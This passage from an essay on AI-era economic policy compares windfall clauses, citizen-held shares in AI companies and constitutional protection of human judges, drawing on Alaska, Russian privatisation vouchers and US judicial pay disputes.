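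The company would have the strongest reason to escape the promise just when the promise became valuable. It could move profits to a subsidiary outside the agreement, or reinvest so heavily that its profits never reached the threshold. A binding contract with a named beneficiary would make this harder, but the beneficiary would then have to sue one of the richest companies in history. The Anishinaabe communities needed a century and a half to enforce a growth clause against governments, even though those governments claimed to act honourably.

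One advantage of a windfall clause is that it doesn't depend on a government's goodwill. Money from a company could reach a foundation that supported human-run clinics even if parliament had lost interest in them, though the clinics would then depend on the company.

#### Citizen-held shares

Universal Basic Capital would give every citizen shares in AI companies. Individuals would own the shares, so a government that wanted the money would have to tax or seize private property. Many constitutions require compensation for seizure, and other shareholders would have good reason to resist a precedent that threatened their own holdings. The shares would therefore be harder to take back than a dividend that parliament sets each year, and the income from them would not pass through the budget. For both reasons, they would do more than a cash benefit to avoid the shifted burden, in which people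 who lose their wages come to depend on the state.

But people may not keep the shares. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply. Ownership of the most valuable companies soon became highly concentrated. A government could forbid sales, but the shares would then be more like a state pension than property, and a later law could change the terms.

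Shares also give people little control. A citizen with one vote in 300 million can't stop a company from doing anything, and a fund manager would probably cast most of the votes. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that people should worry about the long-run stability of any arrangement in which they have no power, even if it leaves them materially comfortable. Owning shares would not achieve the outcome the paper prefers, in which ordinary people can still create economic value and displace established elites.

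Citizens who owned shares in AI companies would also profit when AI replaced human workers. A nurse might own shares in the company whose AI could replace her. She would presumably still vote to protect her job, but her neighbours would gain slightly if she were replaced and lose little.

### Protecting the role itself

A society that wants to keep human judges could require them in its constitution. This would copy the part of Alaska's promise that lasted. Changing Alaska's constitution takes a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature and a majority of voters, so a governor short of money can't do it alone. A constitutional requirement would also stay in force without a yearly vote. Constitutional protection would be most useful for restrictions, which the budget example suggests a government would drop first.

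The wording would have to cover what judges do as well as who they are. If the constitution required only that a human issue every judgment, a court could let an AI system write thousands of decisions a day and employ one person to sign them. A rule that judges must hear the evidence and write their own reasons would be harder to evade, though somebody would still have to check that judges followed it.

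Someone would also have to pay the judges. The US Constitution forbids Congress to cut federal judges' salaries while they hold office, but it does not require Congress to raise them. Between 1969 and 2006, their pay fell by about a quarter after inflation, while the average American worker's pay rose. Congress promised regular increases in a 1989 law, then repeatedly withheld them. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that this violated the constitutional guarantee, and the judges got their money. It took them more than a decade, even though they had a precise promise, a constitutional right and the means to sue.
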